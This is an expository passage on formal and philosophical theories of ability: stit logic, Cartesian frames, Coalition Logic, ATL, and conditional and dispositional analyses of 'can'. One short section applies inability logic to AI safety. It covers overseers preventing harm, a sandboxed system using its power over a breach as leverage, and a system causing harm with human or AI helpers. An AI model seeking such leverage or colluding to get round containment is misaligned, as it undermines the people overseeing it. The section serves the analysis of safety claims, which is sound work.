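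They correct the system by adding the axiom ¬Able ⊥, and prove that the enlarged system yields exactly the sentences valid in Elgesem's models. They also ask whether the original system might have a use. An ability that one could not exercise in any possible circumstances seems to be no ability. But a legislator can draft a law that requires people both to smoke and not to smoke, and a programmer can write an instruction to divide by zero. If "able" covers drafting, and "brings about" means putting into effect, Able ⊥ is at least consistent. This seems to be a different concept, however, because someone who can write an instruction may not be able to make its result come true.

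### Cartesian frames

The table of actions and circumstances can also be treated as a mathematical object, called a Cartesian frame. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a Cartesian frame over a set of worlds *W* as a triple (*A*, *E*, ·). *A* is a set of acts that the agent can freely choose from, *E* is a set of states of the environment, and · assigns a world *a* · *e* in *W* to each act *a* and state *e*. (This *E* is unrelated to Elgesem's operator.) The environment may include other agents and their choices.

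For a set of outcomes *S*, *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) gives three definitions, which for a single agent come to this:

- *S* is ensurable if there is an act *a* such that *a* · *e* is in *S* for every *e*.
- *S* is preventable if there is an act *a* such that *a* · *e* is outside *S* for every *e*.
- *S* is controllable if it is both.

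If φ is the proposition that the outcome is in *S*, then *S* is ensurable when Able φ holds, preventable when Able ¬φ holds, and controllable when both hold. Picking a red card is controllable when the pack is face up, and neither ensurable nor preventable when it is face down.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a driver choosing a route. They give each outcome a number for how much she likes it. At first she knows only the seaside road and the highway, and later she discovers the country road.

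| Act | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With the first two roads, she can ensure an outcome of at least 5 by taking the highway. She can't prevent it, because no road is certain to give her less than 5. She can prevent an outcome of at least 6 but can't ensure it. Once she discovers the country road, she can also ensure at least 6, so that outcome becomes controllable. An outcome of 7 stays out of her control because it needs sun, though she can always prevent it.

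Control in this sense requires an act that guarantees the result does not occur. This is stronger than the condition in deliberative stit, which requires only that the result might not occur. "At least 5" meets the weaker condition because the seaside road in the rain gives her 1.

Two frames can also be compared using a morphism, which consists of a function *g* from the acts of the old frame to the acts of the new one, and a function *h* from the new states of the environment back to the old ones. For every old act *a* and new state *f*, the result of *a* in state *h*(*f*) must be the same world as the result of *g*(*a*) in state *f*. Whatever was ensurable in the old frame is then ensurable in the new one, because if *a* guarantees *S*, every result of *g*(*a*) is also a result of *a*, and so lies in *S*. There is a morphism from the driver's two-road frame to her three-road frame, so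 the extra option cannot take away a guarantee.

Adding columns can remove a guarantee. If roadworks might close the highway, the highway row needs another entry, perhaps a 1, and with only the first two roads the driver can no longer ensure an outcome of at least 5. Garrabrant and colleagues relate their framework to Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds in decision theory, where the best act in a simplified description of a decision may not be the best in a fuller one. A guarantee likewise holds only relative to the circumstances someone has chosen to list.

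### The good player who sometimes misses

If the list of circumstances is realistic, hardly anyone can guarantee anything. An excellent golfer sinks nearly every short putt, but in some circumstances a gust of wind or a twitch of the wrist makes the golfer miss. If ability requires success in every circumstance, the golfer can't sink the putt, and most of what people say about their own abilities is false.

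Some philosophers reply that the golfer has only the general ability to sink such putts. J. L. Austin, who made the missed putt famous, would not have accepted this, because he said he could have holed it in conditions "as they precisely were". Dropping the demand for a guarantee isn't attractive either, because the demand reflects an intuition that Schwarz describes in *Ability, control, and chance*, that someone with an ability does not have to rely on favourable external circumstances. Two recent theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups with Brown's, try to weaken "every" without losing this intuition.

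Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, requires the agent to succeed in all of the very nearest worlds, but not in more distant ones. Ability with control is ◇Rφ, which means the agent has the option of doing φ in a way that would still succeed if things were very slightly different. R is again a kind of □, so this is the stit pattern with fewer worlds in each group. The agent has more control when the nearest world where they fail is further away.

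Kikkert takes the nearest worlds to be those at least as normal as the actual one with respect to the task. In one of her examples, the goddess Artemis hits a practice target, unaware that her brother Apollo has bewitched all the others so that arrows cannot reach them. Artemis could easily have aimed at one of those. Kikkert concludes that Artemis exercised the ability to hit targets, since bewitched targets don't count when assessing that ability, but that she did not exercise the ability to hit targets in bewitched surroundings.

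Kikkert objects to requiring success only in most nearby worlds, because small risks add up. Suppose a translator gets each sentence of a 100-sentence text right in 99 per cent of nearby worlds. If the mistakes are independent, the whole text comes out right in only about 37 per cent of those worlds. The translator would then have exercised an ability on every sentence but not on the text, which Kikkert finds implausible. Requiring success in all of the nearest worlds avoids this problem, because if each sentence comes out right in all of them, so does the text. Good odds are also not enough for control, since someone who rolls a fair die will usually get a number below six without having any control over the result.

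How much this helps the golfer depends on how near the misses are. If only a freak gust would spoil the shot, the misses are remote and the golfer keeps the ability. But if tremors too small to notice can spoil any stroke, every success has a miss very close to it, and the golfer lacks control. Kikkert can still say that sinking the putt is an option for the golfer, but having an option is the weaker kind of ability, which a lucky beginner also has.

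Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, takes the other course and lets abilities be more or less fallible. The account has two steps:

- The fragility of a successful performance is the proportion of close situations in which the agent unintentionally fails, leaving out those in which the agent fails on purpose.
- The fallibility of an ability is the fragility of the least fragile performance among the realistic possibilities.

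Suppose that, of 100 situations close to one in which Austin sinks the putt, he sinks it in 90, misses by accident in 5 and misses on purpose in 5 to cheer up an opponent. Leaving out the deliberate misses, the fragility of his ordinary shot is 5 out of 95, or about 5 per cent. If he also learns a trick shot that usually fails, his ability to sink the putt becomes no more fallible, since he can still use the ordinary shot. In the table, we find the best row and count how many of its cells are failures. "Austin can sink the putt" is true if that number is below a threshold, which is vague and depends on context. In most conversations, someone with a very small chance of shooting a pigeon on a distant roof would fail too often to count as able to shoot it.

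This gives the right answer for the golfer even if the misses are close, but it has the problem that Kikkert points out. In stit theory and Elgesem's logic, someone who sees to φ and sees to ψ by the same action sees to φ and ψ together. This inference fails if "enough" replaces "all", because each result can meet the threshold while the two together do not. That is a serious objection to an account of exercising an ability. It seems less serious for an account of having one, because a person who can translate any sentence in a long text may well be unable to translate the whole text without a mistake.

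Someone who doesn't know the code to a safe may be almost infallibly able to enter the right digits, but in a sense they are still not almost infallibly able to open the safe. Storrs-Fox leaves this case to a fuller theory.

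## What agents can and cannot guarantee when others also act

In a table of actions and circumstances, some of the circumstances may be other people's choices. Unlike the weather, other people can be persuaded to help. If a vault has two locks and each key is held by a different person, neither keyholder can guarantee that it opens, since the other may refuse to turn their key, but together they can open it.

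Coalition Logic is a theory of what groups of agents can guarantee. Pauly (2001) developed it in *Logic for Social Software* to analyse social procedures, such as voting rules, with the methods that computer scientists use on programs. Another such procedure is sharing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. Each person can guarantee themselves a piece they consider at least half the cake, whatever the other does.

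### A game with one move

The simplest model has a finite set *N* of agents and a set of states. In each state every agent has at least one action, all agents act at once, and their actions together determine the next state. A coalition *C* is any group of agents, including the whole of *N* and the empty group ∅. A joint action of *C* consists of one action for each member. If *o*(*s*, *a*, *b*) is the state that results when *C* performs *a* and everyone else performs *b* in state *s*, the truth condition is:

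- ⟨C⟩φ is true at *s* if and only if *C* has a joint action *a* such that, for every joint action *b* of the other agents, φ is true at *o*(*s*, *a*, *b*).

This is the single-agent table again, with the joint actions of *C* as rows and those of everyone else as columns. For the vault and its keyholders, Ann and Bob, it looks like this:

| | Bob turns his key | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ann turns her key | open | shut |
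| Ann waits | shut | shut |

Neither Ann nor Bob alone can guarantee that the vault opens, but ⟨Ann, Bob⟩(the vault opens) is true. Either of them can keep it shut by waiting.

In this model, the agents' actions determine the outcome, so chance plays no part. To describe a worn lock that sometimes jams, we have to add chance as another agent, whose "action" decides whether the lock jams. Ann and Bob can then no longer guarantee that the vault opens.

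When all agents act as one group N, ⟨N⟩φ is true if some combination of actions leads to φ, so it works like ◇. The empty group has nothing to choose, so ⟨∅⟩φ is true only if every combination leads to φ, and it works like □. For any other group C, ⟨∅⟩φ implies ⟨C⟩φ, which implies ⟨N⟩φ.

### The axioms

In *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge*, Ågotnes and Alechina (2011) list the standard axioms, which they credit to Pauly. Together with ordinary propositional logic and the rule that equivalent sentences can replace each other, these axioms yield exactly the sentences that are true in every state of every model.

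| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| ¬⟨C⟩⊥ | No group can guarantee a contradiction. |
| ⟨C⟩⊤ | Every group can guarantee what is true in any case. |
| ¬⟨∅⟩¬φ → ⟨N⟩φ | If φ is not bound to be false, all the agents together can guarantee it. |
| ⟨C⟩(φ ∧ ψ) → ⟨C⟩ψ | A group that can guarantee two things at once can guarantee either of them. |
| (⟨C⟩φ ∧ ⟨D⟩ψ) → ⟨C ∪ D⟩(φ ∧ ψ), if *C* and *D* have no member in common | Separate groups can pool their guarantees. |

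The second axiom conflicts with Elgesem's logic, in which nobody can bring about the unavoidable. Troquard's *Reasoning about coalitional agency and ability in the logics of "bringing-it-about"* extends Elgesem's logic to groups. It gives the empty group no abilities, because it treats ability as potential control towards a goal. In Coalition Logic, by contrast, the empty group can guarantee whatever will happen anyway. This is harmless as long as we don't read "can guarantee" as "makes a difference to".

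Two groups with no members in common can combine their guarantees. Suppose that *C* can guarantee φ by doing *a*, and *D* can guarantee ψ by doing *b*. Because no agent belongs to both groups, *C* can do *a* while *D* does *b*. Doing *a* guarantees φ whatever *D* does, so φ results, and ψ results for the same reason. The argument fails if the groups overlap, because *a* and *b* may require different actions from the same agent.

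Two useful principles follow from pooling:

- A larger group can guarantee whatever a smaller group within it can. The extra members can guarantee ⊤, and pooling φ with ⊤ gives φ.
- If *C* can guarantee φ, the other agents cannot guarantee ¬φ. Otherwise everyone together could guarantee a contradiction.

Pauly mentions an apparent exception to the first principle. A team of football-playing robots may lose its ability to win when a broken robot joins and blocks the opponents' goal. Pauly suggests that a different model may remove the conflict. One such model treats the broken robot's arrival on the pitch as a change of situation. The principle concerns different groups in the same situation, so it then doesn't apply to the team before and after the arrival.

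The fourth axiom is easy to overlook because it seems obvious. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang 2026) omits it from a printed list of the axioms, but it does not follow from the others. To prove this, we can stipulate which sets of states each group can guarantee, without deriving them from a game. Suppose there are two agents and three states, *a*, *b* and *c*. The first agent can guarantee only {*a*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*}, the second agent and the empty group can guarantee only {*a*, *b*, *c*}, and both agents together can guarantee every nonempty set. The other four axioms hold. But if *p* is true only at *a*, and *q* is true only at *a* and *b*, the first agent can guarantee *p* ∧ *q* but not *q*, which violates the fourth axiom. Wang derives the laws of inability directly from the game model, where the fourth axiom is true, so the omission does not affect them.

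Pauly also held that any stipulation of what each group can guarantee corresponds to some game if it meets the conditions behind the axioms. In *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini found that this can fail when there are infinitely many states. In their counterexample, the states are the natural numbers, and a single agent can guarantee any infinite set of them but no finite set. The empty group can guarantee any set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. These abilities meet the conditions but match no game. In a game with one agent, each action leads to one number, so the agent could guarantee a set with a single member. Goranko and colleagues added a condition that excludes such cases and showed that Pauly's axioms remain complete.

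### Guarantees over many moves

Most results take more than one move to achieve. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), introduced a logic, ATL for short, for games that go on indefinitely. It replaces actions with strategies. An agent's strategy prescribes an action for every possible sequence of states so far, so the agent can respond to what others did earlier but not to what they are doing at the same moment. If each member of *C* adopts a strategy, several futures usually remain open, depending on what the other agents do. The main formulas are:

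- ⟨C⟩ next φ: *C* has strategies such that φ is true after one move in all these futures. This is the ⟨C⟩φ of Coalition Logic.
- ⟨C⟩ eventually φ: *C* has strategies such that each of these futures reaches a state where φ is true, though perhaps at different times.
- ⟨C⟩ always φ: *C* has strategies such that φ is true now and at every later state of all these futures.
- ⟨C⟩(φ until ψ): *C* has strategies such that each of these futures reaches a state where ψ is true, and φ is true at every state before that.

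The definition lets strategies depend on the full state, so it doesn't account for information hidden from agents. In a finite model, an algorithm can find every state where a formula about agents' abilities is true.

Alur and colleagues use a railway crossing as an example. A train and a controller take turns:

| State | Who chooses | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Train outside, no request | train | stay outside, or request entry |
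| Train outside, request made | controller | grant, refuse or postpone the request |
| Train outside, permission granted | train | enter, or give up the permission |
| Train inside | controller | keep the gate closed, or reopen it, after which the train is outside |

In the first state, ⟨train⟩ eventually (the train is inside) is false, because the controller can refuse every request. ⟨controller⟩ eventually (the train is inside) is also false, because the train might never make a request. The formula is true for the two together. ATL can therefore distinguish what agents can achieve if they all cooperate from what one agent can achieve against opposition. Alur and colleagues point out that this distinction matters for a processor that needs access to a shared memory, since the other processors might not cooperate.

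Assumptions about the other agents can change these answers. Suppose the controller must grant infinitely many requests if the train makes infinitely many. The train can then guarantee that it gets in by asking again after every refusal. A slightly weaker rule, that the controller may not leave a request pending forever, does not give the train this guarantee, because the controller can comply by refusing every request.

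### What follows from inability

In Wang's logic, a group *C* cannot guarantee φ when ¬⟨C⟩φ is true, which means that for every joint action of *C*, the other agents have some joint action after which φ is false. φ may still be true now or become true later. Ann cannot guarantee that the vault opens, but it will open if she and Bob both happen to turn their keys.

If a group is unable to bring something about, so is every smaller group within it. If the whole night shift is unable to open the vault, for example, so is each guard on it, because the shift can guarantee anything that one of its guards can. The reverse inference fails, because Ann and Bob are each unable to open the vault alone but able to open it together.

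An agent that cannot guarantee a goal also cannot guarantee any stronger goal that implies it. Someone who cannot guarantee that the vault opens today cannot guarantee that it opens today before noon. But someone who cannot guarantee that it opens before noon may still be able to guarantee that it opens today. Similarly, a team that fails at a hard version of a task may still be able to do an easier version, even if no action available to it would have achieved the hard one.

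The group N of all agents is unable to bring about φ exactly when φ will be false whatever anyone does. In symbols, ¬⟨N⟩φ is equivalent to ⟨∅⟩¬φ.

### Matching pennies

When one side cannot guarantee a result, the other side may still be unable to prevent it. The game of matching pennies is an example. Two players each put down a coin at the same moment. Player 1 wins if both coins show the same face, and player 2 wins if they differ.

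| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1 wins | 2 wins |
| Player 1: tails | 2 wins | 1 wins |

Player 1 cannot guarantee a win, because each row contains a win for player 2, and player 2 cannot guarantee one either, because each column contains a win for player 1. One player wins exactly when the other loses, so neither can prevent the other from winning. Choosing by coin toss gives a player a one-half chance of winning whatever the opponent does, but does not guarantee a win.

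Player 2 cannot guarantee a win because no single choice wins against everything player 1 might do, even though each of player 1's choices has a winning reply. If player 1 had to show a coin first, player 2 could guarantee a win by choosing the right reply. Alur and colleagues note that in games where the players take turns, as at the railway crossing, one side can guarantee a result whenever the other cannot prevent it.

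They also describe two versions of a small system that have the same possible histories. At each step, a process sets a variable *x* and its environment sets a variable *y*. The environment has to choose *y* independently of the new value of *x* in the first version, but can base its choice on that value in the second. Only the second environment can guarantee that *x* and *y* are always equal, although they could turn out equal at every step in either version. So a complete list of possible histories is not enough to work out what anyone can guarantee.

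Wang, in *Beyond Ability* (2026), uses matching pennies to distinguish two ways of being unable to guarantee φ. The group may be able to guarantee ¬φ instead, or it may be unable to guarantee either. Together with the cases where the group can guarantee φ, this gives four possibilities:

| Status | Can guarantee φ | Can guarantee ¬φ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | yes | yes | Ann and Bob together, for "the vault opens" |
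| Positive determination | yes | no | Ann, for "the vault stays shut" |
| Adverse determination | no | yes | Ann, for "the vault opens" |
| Full inability | no | no | either player, for "the coins match" |

If a group has full control over φ, the other agents are fully unable with respect to it. The converse fails in matching pennies, where each player alone is fully unable with respect to whether the coins match, though the two together have full control over it.

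### Unable to cause harm

Wang suggests that safety claims about AI systems are often inability claims, such as ¬⟨system⟩harm, and warns that harm may still occur when this formula is true. The formula requires only that the other agents could always do something to avoid the harm. For example, if a system will cause harm unless a guard presses a button at the right moment, the formula is true even if the guard is asleep.

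A stronger claim is that the people overseeing the system can prevent the harm, written in ATL as ⟨overseers⟩ always ¬harm. If this is true, the system has no strategy that guarantees harm will eventually occur. The converse does not hold, because it may be that neither side can guarantee the outcome it wants, as in matching pennies. Even if the overseers can prevent the harm, they may fail to do so.

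*Beyond Ability* proposes a different requirement for systems that run in a sandbox, an environment meant to contain them. A system should be fully unable with respect to a breach, because a system that can guarantee that no breach occurs might use this power as leverage. A perfect sandbox fails this requirement, because it makes a breach impossible, and every group, including the system, can then guarantee that none occurs. One remedy is to add a condition from deliberative stit and count the system's power to avoid a breach only if a breach could otherwise happen.

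An inability claim also has to name the system's possible helpers. A system that cannot cause some harm alone may be able to do so with a user who runs its code, or with another AI system. The claim ¬⟨system⟩harm does not rule this out, just as Ann's inability to open the vault alone does not show that she and Bob cannot open it together. If a group cannot bring something about, no smaller group within it can either, so a claim about the system and all its likely helpers also covers every smaller group of them. Extending the claim to everyone would usually make it false, because it would then mean that the harm is impossible.

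If the helpers can cause the harm by themselves, they can also cause it together with the system, since a group can do anything that some of its members can do without the rest. ⟨system, helpers⟩harm is then true even if the system contributes nothing. To show that the helpers need the system, one must also show ¬⟨helpers⟩harm, which means that the helpers cannot guarantee the harm on their own.

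## Ability as success when the agent tries

A golfer who sinks nearly every short putt still cannot guarantee the next one. An older theory requires less: the golfer can sink the putt if they would sink it if they tried. This is the conditional analysis of ability:

- S can A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

David Hume suggested the idea in 1748, and G. E. Moore defended a version in 1912 with "chose" instead of "tried". Both were interested in free will. Even if determinism is true and someone was bound to stay in their chair, they might have stood up if they had chosen to. So on this analysis, determinism doesn't take away the ability to do otherwise.

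*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) uses Robert Stalnaker's theory to determine when the "would" conditional in this analysis is true. Of the worlds where the agent tries, one is most like the actual world, and the conditional is true if the agent succeeds there. If the agent actually tries, that world is the actual one, because every world is most like itself. The analysis therefore requires success at one particular world, whereas ◇φ requires only that φ be true at some open world.

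This analysis handles the safe example better than ◇ does. The person at the keypad would enter 7304 if they tried to, but would almost certainly fail to open the safe if they tried. So they can enter 7304 but almost certainly can't open the safe.

The analysis also separates difficult actions from merely unlikely ones. Mandelkern and colleagues make Susie, the hopeless darts player, a small child. She is unlikely to hit the bullseye, and at least as unlikely to say "The world is everything that is the case", the first sentence of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. But she would say the sentence if she tried, and we can't claim the same about hitting the bullseye.

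### Counterexamples in both directions

In 1968 Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of small red sweets while having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. Someone with this aversion would take a sweet if they chose to, but they can't choose to, so they can't take one. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, discuss the similar case of Betty, who is in a coma. If Betty tried to raise her arm she would raise it, since she would have to be awake to try. In both cases the conditional is evaluated in a situation where the obstacle is gone, so success if one tried is not sufficient for ability.

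The truth of the conditional "if the agent tried, they would succeed" doesn't seem to be necessary for ability either. When a good golfer tries to sink an easy putt and misses, the conditional is false because it is evaluated at the actual world, where the golfer fails. Most people would still say the golfer has the ability. Someone who can do a handstand would fail if they tried on a shaky boat. A healthy person can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but might not if they tried, because trying would make them concentrate on their breathing.

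A defender can again reply that the golfer has only the general ability, and that the analysis concerns specific ability. Vetter and Jaster point out that the defender must then say that someone who tries to pick up a coin, but has it slip, was unable to pick it up on that occasion. The reply also doesn't help with the sweets example, because the aversion removes the specific ability as well.

Donald Davidson suggested replacing "tried" with a condition on the agent's beliefs and desires. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with Lehrer's aversion can't desire a red sweet either. Adding "and S can try" to the analysis would use "can" to explain "can".

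*Agents' Abilities* (Jaster 2020) reports Christopher Peacocke's response to this problem. Peacocke required that the world where the agent tries be a close one, meaning that we can't reasonably rely on its not coming about. This deals with Betty's case but not the golfer's, because the golfer actually tries and misses.

### Trying something else

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but let the agent try a different action from the one in question. They call the result the act conditional analysis:

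- S can A if and only if some action is practically available to S such that S would A if S tried to do it.

The healthy person can breathe normally because they would do so if they tried, for example, to work on a paper. A golfer whose ball was blown off course by a freak gust was still able to make the shot if aiming to the right of a certain tree would have worked. In the table of actions and circumstances, Brown's definition requires a row with φ in every cell. The act conditional analysis requires only a row with φ in the cell for the circumstances that would actually obtain.

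An action is practically available, roughly, if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing A or of not doing A. Normally the agent has to know that it is such a way. Suppose Lizzie may press one of 100 buttons and doesn't know that the seventh wins a prize. Pressing it is not available to her as a way of winning, so "Lizzie can win" is not clearly true. "Lizzie can press the seventh button" is true, because she knows how to do that. The set of available actions therefore depends on which ability sentence is being evaluated.

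A bystander who knows where the prize is might still say that Lizzie can win and just has to press the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues call this an objective reading, on which an action's availability depends on all the facts, not only on what the agent knows. This reading still requires more than the possibility of success. Suppose Susie and Smith, an expert, are playing darts, and neither knows that the darts are slightly too heavy. Smith is able to hit the bullseye on the objective reading, since he would hit it if he compensated for the weight. Susie wouldn't throw reliably even if she knew about the weight.

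The act conditional analysis also improves on the simple conditional analysis for "cannot but", which is "can" with a negation on each side. In John's lift with the crossed wires, button 1 leads to the basement and button B to the first floor. If he tried to avoid the first floor, he would press B and end up on the first floor. If he tried to avoid the basement, he would press 1 and end up in the basement. The simple conditional analysis therefore implies both that he cannot but go to the first floor and that he cannot but go to the basement. On the act conditional analysis, "S cannot but A" means that S would A whichever available action S tried, so as long as at least one action is available, nobody can be compelled both to do something and not to do it.

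The analysis using practical availability must also handle the example of the red sweets. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that if the person's aversion is so strong that we can't seriously consider their trying to take one, then taking one is not available. But people can have a phobia without knowing it. Someone might reasonably decide to take a red sweet and only then find that they can't even try. Taking one was available in the sense defined, and they would have taken one if they had tried, so the analysis wrongly implies that they could have taken one.

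We could require that the agent be able to try the available action. But trying to do something is usually already acting, so an account of what people are able to try would explain most of ability, and the conditional would add little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related objection, that the theory is incomplete because it doesn't explain why taking a sweet is available to most people but not to Lehrer's character. Mandelkern and colleagues accept some circularity because they want to clarify ability claims, not reduce them to something else. That is a reasonable aim for a theory of what "can" means, but it is less useful to someone who needs to find out whether a particular agent has an ability.

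Things that can't try anything are another difficulty. Mandelkern and colleagues explain a lift's ability to carry 3,000 pounds by what would happen if an operator loaded it and pressed the button. But an asteroid can cause a mass extinction even if nobody can make it hit the Earth.

### Abilities as dispositions

The missed putt and the shaky boat resemble a familiar problem about dispositions. A fragile glass in protective packaging wouldn't break if struck, but it is still fragile, and philosophers say the packaging masks its fragility. In 2008 Michael Fara proposed that an agent is able to A in certain circumstances if and only if the agent is disposed to A when trying to A in those circumstances. On this view, the boat masks the ability to do a handstand without removing it, and a single failure doesn't show that the agent lacks the ability.

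Betty is a harder case, because she may still be disposed to raise her arm when she tries. Fara answered that nothing has a disposition to react to a condition it can't be in. A rubber ball nailed to a wall can't be dropped, so in his view it has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Randolph Clarke objected that a nail doesn't make rubber any less bouncy. Vetter and Jaster side with Clarke and think the case shows a difference between abilities and dispositions. A disposition needs only a mechanism that would respond to a stimulus, even if the stimulus never comes. An ability, in at least one important sense, also requires that the agent can start the action.

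Kadri Vihvelin's more flexible answer is that an ability may be a bundle of dispositions, including dispositions to reason about what to do and to form intentions. Context determines which of them matter, so we may say that Betty is able to raise her arm but unable to try, or that she is unable to raise it. Vetter and Jaster reply that a coma could leave all these dispositions intact while blocking whatever triggers them.

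### Counting successes

Jaster replaces the conditional with a proportion:

- S can A if and only if, among the relevant possible situations where S intends to A, the share in which S does A is high enough.

The success rate is *P*/*I*, where *I* is the number of relevant situations in which the agent has the intention and *P* is the number of those in which the agent also performs the action. The agent's track record covers only actual attempts, so it is evidence of the rate rather than the rate itself. Jaster uses intentions rather than attempts because trying is arguably an action. If ability depended on what happens when the agent tries, we could ask what it is to be able to try, and then to be able to try to try.

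If we hold Betty's coma fixed, she never intends to raise her arm, so *I* is zero, the rate is undefined, and she lacks the ability. Someone with an unsuspected phobia may intend to take a red sweet but never does, so their rate is zero. The golfer's miss is only one failure among many successes. In Kenny's dartboard case, a player who hits the board in 990 situations out of 1,000, and each half in 495, passes a threshold of 0.9 for the board but not for either half.

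How well an agent performs may matter as well as how often the agent succeeds. Jaster offers a toy formula, *m* × *R* + *n* × *A*, where *R* is reliability, *A* is achievement, and *m* and *n* are weights that depend on context. Suppose one pianist gets through a piece in 9 situations out of 10, always with a quality of 0.5, and another in 6 out of 10, always with a quality of 0.9. Their reliability scores are 0.9 and 0.6. If achievement is the average quality over all ten situations, counting failures as zero, their achievement scores are 0.45 and 0.54. The first pianist is better if the weights are equal, but the second is better if only achievement counts.

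Both the threshold and the relevant situations can vary with context. If determinism is true and we hold every fact about an occasion fixed, only one situation remains, so the success rate is either one or zero. In that case, the golfer who missed lacked the ability on that occasion, as the simple conditional analysis also implies.

### Dependence without agency

A high success rate might have nothing to do with the agent. Santorio, in *Ability as Dependence Modality*, describes Ben, a mediocre darts player whose friend Camille is a magician. As soon as Ben lets go of the dart, Camille will steer it to the target. Ben would hit the target if he tried, and he succeeds in every situation that includes Camille. Yet in a clear sense he isn't able to hit it.

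Santorio therefore drops agency and develops the causal idea mentioned earlier. "S is able to A" requires that features of S settle whether S does A, given the laws of nature and certain background facts. It also requires a possibility in which S does A and the outcome depends on S in this way. The claim is false if S's features settle that S does not A, and neither true nor false if they don't settle whether S does A.

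A small causal model shows how this works. Each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *I*: the player intends to throw.
- *S*: the player is skilled.
- *C*: chance favours the player.
- *B*: background circumstances are favourable.
- *T* = min(*I*, max(*S*, *C*)): the player throws well.
- *H* = min(*B*, *T*): the dart hits the target.

Suppose *I* and *B* are both 1. If the player is skilled, max(*S*, *C*) is 1 whatever the value of *C*, so the dart hits. If the player is unskilled, *H* equals *C*, so the result depends on chance. "She is able to hit the target" is true of the skilled player and neither true nor false of the unskilled one.

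This account does not require the subject to try, or even to have a mind, so it covers steel's ability to withstand a certain pressure and people's ability to digest food and fall asleep. However, the account depends heavily on what counts as background. Santorio considers a lottery that only people whose names begin with A can win. "Ava is able to win" can then sound true, which he explains by treating the drawing of her ticket as background and her name as one of her own features. But a lucky throw could then count as background too. Setting *C* to 1 in the model would make the unskilled player able to hit the target, and only context rules this out.

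### Three players and a threshold

Suppose three players each intend to hit the bullseye in 1,000 relevant situations. The novice hits it in 1, the regular in 600 and the expert in 990. Can each player hit it?

| Account | Novice: 1 | Regular: 600 | Expert: 990 | What has to be chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple conditional, next throw | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled, strictly speaking | which unlikely misses to ignore |
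| Act conditional, next throw | unsettled | unsettled unless another available action would work | the same | which actions are available |
| Act conditional, in general | presumably no | depends on context | yes | a "suitable" proportion of normal situations |
| Fara | presumably no | unclear | yes | how strong the disposition must be |
| Jaster | rate 0.001 | rate 0.6 | rate 0.99 | how high a rate is enough |
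| Santorio | neither true nor false | neither true nor false | true if background facts exclude the misses | which facts are background |

For the next throw, the simple conditional analysis itself sets no threshold of reliability. If whether a player hits is a matter of chance, nothing settles in advance that they would hit if they tried. We might instead give the conditional a probability of 0.001, 0.6 or 0.99, depending on the player. That probability is how likely the player is to have the ability, not how reliable a player must be to have it.

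On the act conditional analysis, whether a player who misses was able to hit the bullseye depends on why they missed. Suppose the expert's ten misses are all due to draughts that a different aim would have overcome. On the objective reading, the expert was able to hit the bullseye even on those throws. If the expert's arm failed and no other available action would have worked, the expert was not able to hit it.

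For general ability, Mandelkern and colleagues require success in a suitable proportion of normal situations. They note that the proportion can be low for a difficult basketball shot, just as "rats carry bubonic plague" may be true although few rats do. But if a low proportion can be enough, something other than the word "generally" must explain why one hit in 1,000 isn't. What counts as normal is also unclear. One person might be able to memorise a pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and another only while listening to classical music. If the speaker's intentions decide which situations count, requiring those situations to be normal adds nothing.

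Fara's definition sets no threshold, but a theory of dispositions may add one. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, whose work inspired Jaster, hold that a thing has a disposition if it responds in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs. If Fara's account is combined with their theory, it needs a threshold too.

The threshold is less visible in Santorio's model because the model records skill as 0 or 1, although the players' actual skill is a matter of degree. If draughts cause all ten of the expert's misses and we treat still air as background, the expert hits in all 990 remaining situations, and the ability claim is true. If draughts cause five misses and an unsteady hand causes the other five, the expert still misses in 5 of the 995 situations without a draught. The claim is then neither true nor false unless we exclude those five misses as well.

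Jaster's account makes the choice of threshold explicit. With a threshold of 0.5, both the regular and the expert can hit the bullseye, while with 0.95 only the expert can. But the higher threshold implies that the regular is unable to hit the bullseye, which is odd to say of someone who hits it more often than not. One remedy is to use two thresholds, so that a player is able above the higher one, unable below the lower one, and neither in between. This would fit people's reluctance to say either that a mediocre player can hit the bullseye or that they can't, but it means choosing two numbers.

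Whether an agent meets a threshold also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. If throws are independent, the novice's chance of hitting the bullseye at least once in 1,000 throws is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, which is slightly better than the regular's chance with a single throw. With a threshold of 0.6, the novice is therefore able to hit the bullseye within 1,000 throws, but not with a single throw.

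## How ability depends on circumstances

A trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the specific ability to serve. Miles from a court and without a racquet, she has only the general ability.

The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which also describes two other distinctions that are easy to mistake for this one. An ability is more *global* if the agent can exercise it in a wider range of circumstances, and more *local* if the range is narrower. If the player can serve only in still air on a good court, her ability is local, but she still has it when she is at home, so a local ability need not be a specific one.

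Kadri Vihvelin draws the other distinction, between narrow and wide abilities. An ability is *narrow* if the agent has it because of their internal constitution alone, so that an exact duplicate would have it too. It is *wide* if it also depends on the surroundings. Suppose the player is on court with her racquet but has sprained her wrist. She temporarily lacks the narrow ability to serve, but she keeps the general ability because she can serve at most other times.

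Some general abilities depend on more than the agent's constitution. Jaster's example is the ability to baptise. People who have it keep it as they move from place to place, but the ability depends partly on the social practices around them.

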